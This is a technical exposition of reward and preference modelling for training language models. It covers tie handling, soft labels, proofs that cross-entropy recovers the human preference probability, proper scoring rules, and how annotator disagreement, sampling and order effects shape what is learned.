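Annotators sometimes cannot choose between two responses, but some datasets record a winner anyway. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found a pair in a binary version of UltraFeedback in which both responses describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave each a score of 8.5, yet the dataset records one as the winner. When the model being trained scores the two equally, the binary loss has a gradient of −1/2 with respect to the score difference, so training pushes the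 scores apart even though GPT-4 rated the responses the same.

Suppose five of ten annotators prefer $y$, two prefer $y'$ and three call it a tie. The fitted probability depends on how the developer handles the ties.

| Treatment of the three ties | What cross-entropy fits |
|---|---|
| Force a choice | between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on how the three choose |
| Discard them | 5/7, or 0.71 |
| Label them 1/2 | 6.5/10, or 0.65 |
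| Make a tie a third outcome | 0.5 for $y$, 0.2 for $y'$, 0.3 for a tie |

Discarding ties wastes data and makes opinion look more lopsided than it is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 asked annotators to mark each preference at one of four strengths, then merged the two strongest levels and discarded the rest.

The two-term loss also works with any soft label $z$ between 0 and 1 in place of $c$, and the gradient becomes $P - z$. A tie, labelled 1/2, therefore pulls the output towards 1/2. Soft labels can also record the share of several annotators who chose the first response. Because the loss is linear in the label, three records labelled 1, 1 and 0 have the same total loss as three copies of the pair labelled 2/3. If the developer keeps only one copy, the best output for that pair is still 2/3, but the pair has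 a third as much weight relative to the rest of the data.

Liu and colleagues generalise this to labels of any fineness. They assume that the average label equals the preference probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x, y, y'] = P^*(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

Under this assumption, they prove that binary and finer labels give the same expected loss for every model. If the preference probability is 0.8, for example, annotators could label the pair 1 with probability 0.6 and 1/2 with probability 0.4. Finer labels help when data are limited because they vary less around the average, and so do the gradients. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on unfamiliar data. Including some ties also helped, even with the number of training examples held constant.

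The assumption is safer for binary labels than for finer ones. When annotators must choose one of the two options, it follows from drawing them at random, because the preference probability is defined as the average of their choices. When they can also call a tie, the assumption requires that those who do would split evenly in a forced choice. If all three annotators who called a tie in the example would choose $y$, the forced-choice probability is 0.8, but the soft labels give 0.65.

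Liu and colleagues defend the assumption as "wisdom of the crowd" and cite Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess an ox's weight, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. But those guesses all estimated one fact, whereas an annotator who marks a response "slightly better" is usually reporting a personal preference. The researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. That gives the label a numerical meaning, but it changes the task from choosing a response to predicting other people's choices.

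A label of 1/2 also doesn't distinguish a pair that all annotators call a tie from one where half of them strongly prefer each response. A model with three outputs, one for each response winning and one for a tie, can distinguish these cases. Its loss is the negative log of the probability it assigned to the observed outcome. The two responses' win probabilities sum to one minus the probability of a tie.

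Guo and colleagues build a three-outcome version of the Bradley–Terry model, based on work by Rao and Kupper from 1967. A response must lead by a margin $\alpha$ before its chance of winning reaches one half. With $\mu = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$,

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma(\mu - \alpha), \qquad P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma(-\mu - \alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The gradient of the loss on a tie is

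$$\sigma(\mu+\alpha) - \sigma(-\mu+\alpha),$$

which is zero when the scores are equal and otherwise pulls them together. A label of one half in the ordinary model has the same effect, with a gradient of $\sigma(\mu) - 1/2$.

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for every pair. Two responses with equal scores then each have a 38% chance of winning, with a 24% chance of a tie. That is the highest tie probability the model can assign, so it can't represent a pair that most annotators call a tie. To separate indifference from disagreement, the model would need a tie probability that can vary between pairs independently of the score difference.

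Guo and colleagues used these formulas to train policies directly, as DPO does, and measured how often each policy's implied score was higher for the preferred response. On human-labelled comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a training set with 17% ties raised their method's accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5% and lowered DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%. On UltraFeedback, with 20% ties, both methods lost accuracy. DPO had to treat each tie as a win for one side, so the comparison doesn't show whether a third outcome works better than a label of one half.

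### Reasoning before the verdict

A generative judge may write out its reasoning before it answers "A" or "B". The label shows which response the annotator preferred, but nothing in the data shows which reasoning the judge should have written. The judge could reach the same verdict through many different texts, so its probability for "A" is a sum over all of them:

$$P_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_{t} \pi_\theta(t \mid x,y,y')\;\pi_\theta(\text{A} \mid x,y,y',t).$$

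Here $t$ is a reasoning trace, the first factor is the probability that the judge writes it, and the second is the probability that the judge then answers "A". *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines the probability of an answer this way and distinguishes it from the probability that the same model gives the answer without reasoning. The sum has too many terms to compute, so developers estimate it from sampled traces.

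The loss is minus the logarithm of this sum, which differs from the average of separate losses for each trace. Suppose 70% of a judge's traces lead it to "A" with probability 0.99 and the rest lead it to "A" with probability 0.01. The sum is 0.696. If the annotator preferred the first response, the correct loss is 0.36. Averaging the separate losses gives 1.39, because each trace that favours "B" has a loss of 4.6. When 70% of annotators prefer the first response, minimising the average of separate losses would push the probability of "A" towards 0.7 after every trace, whereas the correct loss only requires the probabilities to average 0.7 across traces.

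Reinforcement learning that rewards matching verdicts favours a judge that always gives the majority verdict, as explained in the previous section, because the expected reward is the likelihood of the label. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of that likelihood, which divides each comparison's gradient by the likelihood and so gives more weight to labels the judge considered unlikely. With annotators split 70 to 30, the optimum is then $P = 0.7$ instead of $P = 1$.

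Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, restore the logarithm for a judge that reasons about each response separately. After each trace, they ask the model whether the response is good and take the probability of "Yes". Let $\bar p(y)$ be this probability averaged over traces. They define

$$P_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{\bar p(y)}{\bar p(y) + \bar p(y')},$$

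which is a Bradley–Terry model with $\ln \bar p(y)$ as the score. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\big(1 - P_\theta(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \ln \bar p(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \ln \bar p(y_l)\big).$$

The first factor, with its minus sign, is again the prediction minus the label. Feng and colleagues estimate both factors from four sampled traces per response. They reinforce each trace for the preferred response in proportion to the probability of "Yes" that followed it, and discourage each trace for the other response in the same proportion. The estimate is approximate with four traces, but it approaches the true gradient as the number of traces grows.

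Dropping the first factor, so that every comparison had the same weight, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on comparisons of mathematical answers. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with no reasoning scored 69.2% and 77.2%, respectively. Reasoning with the correct likelihood therefore raised accuracy by 4.4 points in mathematics and 1.3 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, though the smaller gain could easily be chance with 1,000 test pairs.

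Feng and colleagues tested accuracy with a single trace per response, generated by always taking the most probable next token. Their results therefore show how often the judge picks the preferred response, but not whether the judge's probability for that response, summed over traces, matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

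## Why the optimum is the human preference probability

Munos and colleagues give the central result in a single sentence, without a proof. Let $P_{\text{opt}}$ be the population optimum, which is the antisymmetric function of a prompt and two responses with the lowest expected loss $L$. Then

$$P_{\text{opt}}(y \succ y' \mid x) = P^*(y \succ y' \mid x) = \Pr_{Z\sim\nu}\big(Z \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y' \text{ given } x\big)$$

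for every prompt $x$ in the support of $\rho$, every response $y$ in the support of $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ and every response $y'$ in the support of $\pi'(\cdot\mid x)$.

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce, so the result covers only comparisons that could appear in the data. If every prompt in the data is in English, two functions that agree on English prompts but differ on Welsh ones have the same expected loss. Munos and colleagues assume that $\rho$ gives every prompt a positive probability, which removes the restriction on prompts but not the one on responses.

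### One prompt and one pair

Fix a prompt and two responses. Write $p$ for the preference probability $P^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$ and $q$ for the model's output. An annotator drawn from $\nu$ prefers $y$ with probability $p$, so the label $c$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$. The model doesn't know which annotator will turn up, so $q$ is the same for all of them. The expected loss on this pair is therefore

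$$f(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Its derivative is

$$f'(q) = -\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The denominator is positive whenever $q$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative has the same sign as $q-p$. The loss falls until $q$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards. The second derivative,

$$f''(q) = \frac{p}{q^2} + \frac{1-p}{(1-q)^2},$$

is positive everywhere, so the curve bends upwards throughout and $q=p$ is its only minimum.

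If every annotator prefers $y$, then $p=1$ and the loss is $-\ln q$, which decreases to its minimum of zero at $q=1$. A sigmoid outputs exactly 1 only for an infinite logit, so a network can get arbitrarily close to this minimum but cannot reach it.

The result holds even if annotators lack settled opinions. If some of them click at random, $p$ is still the probability that a record shows $y$ as the winner, and the minimum is still at $p$. The optimum then reflects the random clicks as well as the preferences.

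### Every pair at once

The full expected loss is the average of $f$ over the prompts and pairs in the data distribution. An unrestricted function can take any value at one pair without affecting its value at another, so it can minimise each term of the average separately by returning the preference probability everywhere.

At each pair, the expected loss of any function $Q$ is at least that of $P^*$, so the same is true of the average over pairs. If $Q$ differs from $P^*$ at any pair with positive probability, its average loss is strictly higher. Responses are finite strings of tokens, so every pair in the support has positive probability and the optimum is unique there. With continuous data, such as images treated as points in space, a minimizer must equal $P^*$ only at almost every pair, because changing it at a single point leaves the average unchanged.

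Suppose the data contain two pairs equally often, with preference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. An unrestricted function can fit each pair separately, so it recovers both probabilities. A model that had to give both pairs the same output would return their average, 0.6, which is wrong for both.

Requiring antisymmetry also restricts which functions the model can represent, but it cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the preference probability is itself antisymmetric.

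Requiring antisymmetry can even help. Suppose $y$ always comes from an old chatbot and $y'$ from a new one, and the two never write the same response. The data then show each pair in only one order, so an unrestricted function could return anything for the reverse order. An antisymmetric function that gives the right probability for the observed order also gives the right one for the reverse order, because it must return one minus the first probability.

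### Entropy plus divergence

The second proof needs no calculus. The earlier example split a loss of 0.639 into 0.611 of entropy and 0.028 of KL divergence, and the same split works for every $p$ and $q$:

$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The cross-entropy $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$ equals the entropy $H(p)$ plus the divergence $p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. The entropy doesn't contain $q$, so training can reduce only the divergence. If the divergence is never negative and is zero only at $q=p$, the cross-entropy is smallest when $q$ equals the human preference probability $p$.

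Both facts come from the inequality $\ln t \le t-1$. The line $t-1$ touches the logarithm at $t=1$ and lies above it everywhere else. For $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; (q-p) + \big((1-q)-(1-p)\big) = 0,$$

with equality only when $q/p = 1$. Averaging over prompts and pairs then gives

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(P^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_\theta)\big].$$

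Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this decomposition for Bradley–Terry reward models. They start from the records instead of from a population of annotators. Let $T(x,y,y')$ be the probability that a record shows prompt $x$ with $y$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser. The preference probability encoded in the data is then

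$$\frac{T(x,y,y')}{T(x,y,y') + T(x,y',y)},$$

which is simply the share of the pair's records that $y$ wins. They group the two possible outcomes for each pair, and the loss becomes a cross-entropy between this share and the model's output. Pairs of identical responses contribute a constant, because a Bradley–Terry model always gives them 1/2.

Although the theorem concerns Bradley–Terry models, the step for each pair uses only the fact that the model's probabilities for the two orders sum to one, so it applies unchanged to any antisymmetric preference model. For exact recovery, Pukdee and colleagues also require that some assignment of scores reproduce the true probabilities. An unrestricted preference model doesn't need this condition, because it doesn't have to derive its probabilities from scores.

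### The loss of a perfect model

Suppose seven in ten annotators prefer $y$. The table gives the loss for four possible outputs, using natural logarithms.

| Model's output $q$ | Loss if $y$ wins | Loss if $y$ loses | Expected loss | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
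| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

When 70% of annotators prefer one response, a model that outputs 0.7 for it is optimal, and its expected loss is 0.611, the entropy of the annotators' choices. A model that outputs 0.9 picks the right favourite but has a higher expected loss than one that outputs 0.5. At 0.99, the expected loss is about twice that of the 0.5 model, and almost all of it comes from the 30% of annotators who disagree.

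It is therefore hard to judge a model's quality from its loss alone. If half the pairs in a dataset split annotators 70 to 30 and the other half are unanimous, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.305. A loss of 0.62 would be poor on that dataset but nearly perfect on one made up entirely of 70–30 pairs. Developers usually can't compute the lowest possible loss because, with one label per pair, they don't know how divided the annotators are.

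We can still compare two models by their expected losses on the same data distribution. The difference between the losses equals the difference between the models' average divergences from the true human preference probabilities, because the entropy term is the same for both and cancels. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that weather forecast scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some places and seasons are harder to predict than others.

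The excess loss also weights errors in log-odds unevenly. In terms of the logit $s$, the expected loss on a pair has first derivative $\sigma(s)-p$ and second derivative $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$. (The appendix by Pukdee and colleagues gives the first derivative with its sign reversed, but its second derivative is right.) The second derivative measures how sharply the loss curves, and it shrinks towards zero as the output approaches 0 or 1. For example, a model that outputs 0.98 when the truth is 0.99 is off by 0.70 in log-odds, but its excess loss is only 0.003. When the truth is 0.5, the same error in log-odds lowers the output to 0.33 and gives an excess loss of 0.061, about 19 times as much. Cross-entropy therefore does little to correct errors in the log-odds of near-unanimous pairs.

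### Other losses

Cross-entropy is not the only loss with its minimum at the preference probability. The squared error $(q-c)^2$ has the expected value

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $q=p$. Here too a part remains that no model can remove. At $p=0.7$ it is 0.21.

The absolute error $|q-c|$ looks like a harmless variation, but it has a different optimum. Its expected value is

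$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q.$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at one end. If $p$ is above 1/2, the line slopes down and the best output is 1; if $p$ is below 1/2, the best output is 0. A model trained this way predicts the majority's choice as if it were unanimous. The earlier reinforcement learning reward, given when a judge's sampled verdict matches the label, has the same effect because its expected value is one minus the absolute error.

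Classification error counts a mistake whenever the model favours the response that lost. It depends only on which side of 1/2 the output falls, so at $p=0.7$ outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same expected error.

| Output $q$, with $p=0.7$ | Squared error | Absolute error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 (guessing) |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 0.300 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
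| 0.99 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.300 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

At $q=1$ cross-entropy is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to the choice that three in ten annotators make. The other three losses stay finite. A developer who chose models by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer an output of 0.7 to 1.

### Strictly proper losses

Statisticians call cross-entropy and squared error strictly proper. Let $L(p,q)$ be the expected loss when the truth is $p$ and the prediction is $q$. A loss is proper if

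$$L(p,q) \ge L(p,p) \quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $q=p$. Classification error is proper but not strictly, because the truth is among its best predictions without being the only one. Absolute error isn't proper at all. Gneiting and Raftery prove the corresponding point about the linear score, which pays a forecaster the probability she gave to what happened. They call it intuitively appealing, and it tempts forecasters to exaggerate whatever they think most likely.

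The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters couldn't exploit by misreporting their beliefs. He proposed the squared error. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and in 1956 John McCarthy became the first to state the general property clearly. The same mathematics applies to preference models: if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe, a model minimizes that expected loss by predicting the true human preference probability.

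Leonard Savage's paper of 1971 gave the theory its best-known form, in a study of how to get people to state their personal probabilities. Savage himself called his formula "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supply a rigorous version. Written for losses and two outcomes, the recipe starts with any strictly concave function $H$ on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends downwards throughout. If $H$ has a derivative $H'$, the losses for the two possible labels are

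$$\ell(q,1) = H(q) + (1-q)H'(q), \qquad \ell(q,0) = H(q) - qH'(q).$$

The expected loss is then

$$p\,\ell(q,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(q,0) = H(q) + (p-q)H'(q).$$

The right-hand side is the height at $p$ of the tangent to the curve $H$ at $q$. Because $H$ bends downward, the tangent lies above the curve everywhere except at $q$. The expected loss is therefore at least $H(p)$, and equals it only when $q=p$.

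Taking $H$ to be the entropy gives cross-entropy, and $H(q)=q(1-q)$ gives squared error. In the 70–30 example, the line that touches the entropy curve at 0.9 has a height of 0.765 at 0.7, where the curve has a height of 0.611. The gap of 0.154 is the KL divergence from the table. For classification error, $H$ is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, whose graph is two straight segments. The line along a segment touches every point of it, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same error. Conversely, apart from technical conditions, every strictly proper loss arises in this way from some strictly concave $H$.

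Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a loss is strictly proper if and only if, whatever the data distribution, the expected loss is lowest only for a model that gives the true distribution of the outcome for almost every input. In preference modelling, the input is a prompt with two responses and the outcome is the annotator's choice. The result of Munos and colleagues about preference models is therefore a special case, and it would still hold if cross-entropy were replaced with any other strictly proper loss.

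The choice of loss still matters for models that fall short of the optimum. In the tables above, outputs of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same squared-error loss, but 0.5 has the lower cross-entropy loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with infinite data, and that strictly proper losses also behave differently on finite samples.

A theorem by Schervish from 1989, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, helps explain the disagreement. Under mild conditions, a proper loss is a weighted sum of the costs of many simple decisions. In each decision, someone bets on $y$ whenever the model's output exceeds a threshold $t$. They pay $t$ if they bet and $y$ loses, and $1-t$ if they don't bet and $y$ wins. Squared error gives every threshold the same weight. Cross-entropy gives threshold $t$ a weight of

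$$\frac{1}{t(1-t)},$$

which is 4 at $t=0.5$ and 101 at $t=0.99$. When the truth is 0.7, an output of 0.9 leads to wrong bets at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and an output of 0.5 leads to missed bets at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. Cross-entropy gives more weight to the higher range, so it penalises the overconfident model more.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, argue that two separate theories underlie preference training. Savage's theory justifies the loss, while the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose. They call Savage's properness the "core normative safeguard" when RLHF fits a reward model. A pairwise preference model keeps the loss but drops the assumption about human choice, so the minimum stays at the true human preference probabilities even when no set of scores could express them.

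### What the proofs assume

Both proofs are about the function with the lowest loss. Gradient descent may not reach that function, because cross-entropy is convex in the logit but not generally in the parameters of a neural network. The conclusion that the lowest-loss function gives the human preference probability also depends on four premises.

1. Annotators come from the same distribution $\nu$ whichever pair they see. This is what makes $p$ the probability of the label at every pair. The records always determine the share of wins among the people who judged a pair, but if lawyers judge all the legal questions, that share describes lawyers and not the population as a whole.

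2. The pair lies within the support of the data distribution. Elsewhere the loss has no influence on the output. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible response some positive probability, so in principle the support may include every response. Most of them are so improbable that no dataset will ever contain them.

3. The model family contains the true preference probability. An unrestricted family certainly does, but a smaller one is enough. The preference probability has the lowest expected loss of all functions, so it also has the lowest loss in any family to which it belongs.

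4. The loss is an expectation over the whole data distribution. Real training minimises an average over a sample.

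## Whose preference the probability describes

The proofs assume that annotators come from the same distribution $\nu$ whichever pair they see. Under that assumption the preference probability is an average over people. If annotator $z$ prefers $y$ with probability $p_z$, then

$$P^*(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\nu}[\,p_Z\,].$$

An annotator with a settled opinion has a $p_z$ of 0 or 1, while one who might answer differently tomorrow has a value in between. The preference probability is the average of $p_z$ over the population, so it may not match any individual annotator's. For example, if 80% of a population prefers $y$ with probability 0.9 and the other 20% prefers it with probability 0.2, the preference probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$.

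The average also leaves out how much people care. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), no method can learn the average reward across users from anonymous preferences. Suppose each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. In one town, everybody scores $y$ above $y'$ by 0.69. In another, 70% of people score $y$ higher by 3 and 30% score it lower by 10. The preference probability is 0.67 in both towns, so a perfect preference model would give the same output for both. But the average score difference is +0.69 in the first and −0.9 in the second, so someone who wanted the highest average score would choose $y$ in the first town and $y'$ in the second.

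### What a value of 0.5 can mean

A preference probability of 0.5 can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal camps disagree completely. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much binary labels from different people leave open. In their model an annotator may prefer $y$, prefer $y'$ or have no preference, and an interface that forces a choice turns "no preference" into the toss of a fair coin. They describe each pair by three quantities:

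- $\mu$ is the probability of preferring $y$ minus the probability of preferring $y'$.
- $\alpha$ is the probability of having no preference.
- $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement. Count a preference for $y$ as +1, a preference for $y'$ as −1 and no preference as 0, and take each person's average. Then $\tau$ is the variance of these averages across people.

The forced choice favours $y$ with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, so the labels determine $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

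$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

At a preference probability of 0.76, for example, $\mu$ is 0.52. Up to 48% of responses could be hidden ties. There could also be no ties, with persistent disagreement anywhere from 0 to 0.73. The range is widest at a preference probability of 0.5, where three very different populations produce the same labels.

| Population | Preference probability | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Share with no preference, if the interface allows it |
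|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with firm opinions | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone thinks the two are equal | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice identifies the two camps. Two different people disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$, and one person asked twice gives different answers with probability $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$, so the rates differ by $\tau/2$. Letting annotators report no preference identifies the ties. A developer needs both kinds of data to distinguish all three populations.

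This takes many labels for any single pair. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of labels and 64 labels with a "no preference" option. Their proven guarantee requires far more, about 36,000 ordinary labels and 9,000 repeats for a single pair at 95% confidence with the same settings, although such worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic.

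Measuring the average over a whole dataset takes far fewer labels per pair, because the gap between the two disagreement rates can be averaged over pairs. If one annotator labels each pair twice and another labels it once, the data show how often annotators disagree with themselves and how often they disagree with each other. The main danger is that an annotator may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their opinion look firmer than it is.

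### Three options instead of two

A third response can also reveal a split in people's preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) credits this result to "Qin et al.", but the paper it cites is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025). The 2025 paper assumes that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that each person has their own weights $\beta$. It aims to recover how these weights are distributed across the population.

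One binary choice per person isn't enough, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$. If the first half's score difference for a pair is $s$, the second half's is $-s$, and the preference probability is

$$\tfrac12\sigma(s) + \tfrac12\sigma(-s) = \tfrac12.$$

This holds for every pair and every $\beta$, including $\beta = 0$, where everyone is indifferent.

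Suppose people choose among a short, a medium and a long response. Half the population scores them −1, 0 and 1, and the other half scores them 1, 0 and −1. If people choose each response with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score, a person picks their favourite 67% of the time, the medium response 24% and their least favourite 9%. Across the population, the medium response gets 24% of the choices and the other two get 38% each, whereas each would get a third if everyone were indifferent.

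Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. One choice per person from three or more options identifies the distribution of people's weights on known features if the features vary enough in every direction, the weights are independent of what people see, and extreme weights are rare enough. Knowing the features is the hardest requirement to meet with text, since nobody has a complete list of what makes people prefer one response to another.

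Raheja and Pochhi overstate the result when they call rankings of three or more responses necessary. Choosing a single favourite out of three is enough. Binary choices also work if each person makes many of them on sufficiently varied pairs, as Chidambaram and colleagues themselves prove.

### Three consistent people and a cycle

Averaging people's preferences can produce a pattern that no individual has. In an appendix, Munos and colleagues describe three people who each score three responses. The first person's scores for $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are 2, 1 and 3, the second person's are 4, 6 and 5, and the third person's are 9, 8 and 7. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preference is cyclic, because two of the three people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$.

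| Comparison | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ over $y_2$ | yes | no | yes | 2/3 |
| $y_2$ over $y_3$ | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |
| $y_3$ over $y_1$ | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |

This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. The earlier cycle has the same preference probabilities as the table once $y_1$ and $y_2$ are swapped, but it came from people who were indifferent in ways that no ranking allows. Binary labels from different people therefore can't show whether a cycle comes from consistent rankings or from partial indifference.

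A cycle among people with consistent rankings can't be much stronger than this one. Each person can agree with at most two of the three comparisons, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2. If the shares in a large dataset add up to more than 2, either some individuals have cyclic preferences or different people labelled different pairs. For example, if person 3 judged only the first comparison, person 2 only the second and person 1 only the third, the recorded preferences for each pair would be unanimous and the sum would be 3.

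What a reward model learns from a preference cycle depends on how developers sampled the responses, but scores can also fail without a cycle. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove that a reward model can recover the preferences of an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula. They warn, however, that such methods could have trouble when annotators have diverse viewpoints.

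The average of two Bradley–Terry annotators may not follow a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the population prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at odds of 9 to 1, and $y_2$ to $y_3$ at the same odds. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this half must prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ at odds of 81 to 1. The other half is indifferent among all three. The population then prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, and $y_1$ to $y_3$ with probabilities 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74 respectively. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two would give 0.84 for the third, but a pairwise preference model can represent all three.

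### Who labels which comparison

Return to the population in which 80% of people prefer $y$ with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.2. If each group supplies half the labels for these comparisons, the optimum is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55,$$

although the population value is 0.76. More data of the same kind only brings the model closer to 0.55. If the smaller group supplied more than four sevenths of the labels, the model would favour $y'$.

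Chidambaram and colleagues rule out such imbalances by assuming that a person's type is unrelated to the prompts they see, because developers assign prompts to annotators at random. This assumption is reasonable when a platform does assign tasks at random, but much less so when annotators pick their own tasks, experts judge questions in their own field, or users compare answers to their own questions. The model's probabilities may then describe lawyers' preferences on one prompt and teenagers' on the next, and its output would not show that the group had changed.

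A developer who knows each annotator's group can correct the imbalance by weighting the loss. In the example, the larger group has 80% of the population but 50% of the labels, so its comparisons get a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and the smaller group's comparisons get $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The optimum is then 0.76 again. However, uneven weights make the average noisier. By a standard approximation, 1,000 labels weighted this way give about the same precision as 735 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't help where a group labelled no comparisons, or where the people who labelled a pair differ from the rest of their group.

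Random assignment makes $\nu$ the same for every pair, but $\nu$ still describes the people the developer recruited. The objective therefore recovers the recruits' preferences, which may differ from those of the people who will use the chatbot.

### Disagreement, mistakes and screen order

Annotators can disagree because they want different things or because some of them made mistakes. You can't tell which from an agreement rate, because two people drawn at random agree on a pair with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ whatever the reason for the split, where $p$ is the preference probability. At $p = 0.76$, they agree with probability 0.64.

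People can answer an opinion poll differently without anyone making a mistake. In the figures that Chidambaram and colleagues used to simulate annotators, 84% of Mexican respondents supported using the army against drug traffickers, 13% opposed it, and 3% refused to answer or didn't know. If everyone had to choose a side, support would be between 84% and 87%, depending on how the last group chose.

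Saravanan and colleagues report that a 2025 analysis of preference datasets by Zhang and others (a different team from the one behind the General Preference Model) found that disagreement often reflects vague tasks, response style or refusals, not just annotators' errors. If so, treating the minority label as noise would often discard a real preference. But the evidence on how persistent these disagreements are is weak. Saravanan and colleagues tested their repeat-label method only on synthetic data, so their results show that the method can measure persistence, but not how persistent real annotators' disagreements are.

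The effect of mistakes depends on whether they favour one response. Suppose every annotator has the same chance $e$ of clicking the response they like less. The optimum becomes

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = p + e\,(1-2p).$$

If people mistakenly pick the response they like less with probability $e = 0.1$, a preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. Random mistakes therefore make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. As long as people are wrong less than half the time, the response the majority prefers is still picked more often, and a developer who knew $e$ could recover the original probability exactly.

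One-sided mistakes are worse. Suppose everyone would prefer a correct answer to a polished but false one if they noticed the error, but only 40% notice it. The correct answer is then chosen 40% of the time, so the model learns a probability of 0.4 for it and ranks the false answer higher. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the problem, because people who missed the error once would probably miss it again, and $\tau$ wouldn't distinguish their mistake from a firm opinion.

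Survey researchers have long known that the order of options can affect people's answers. Suppose annotators would prefer response $y$ to another response with probability 0.70, or log-odds of 0.85, if order had no effect, but appearing first on the screen adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds. They then choose $y$ 79% of the time when it appears first and 59% of the time when it appears second. If the developer randomises the order, $y$ wins 69% of the time overall, close to the true 70%. If $y$ always appears first, perhaps because it comes from the newer chatbot, it wins 79% of the time in the labels.

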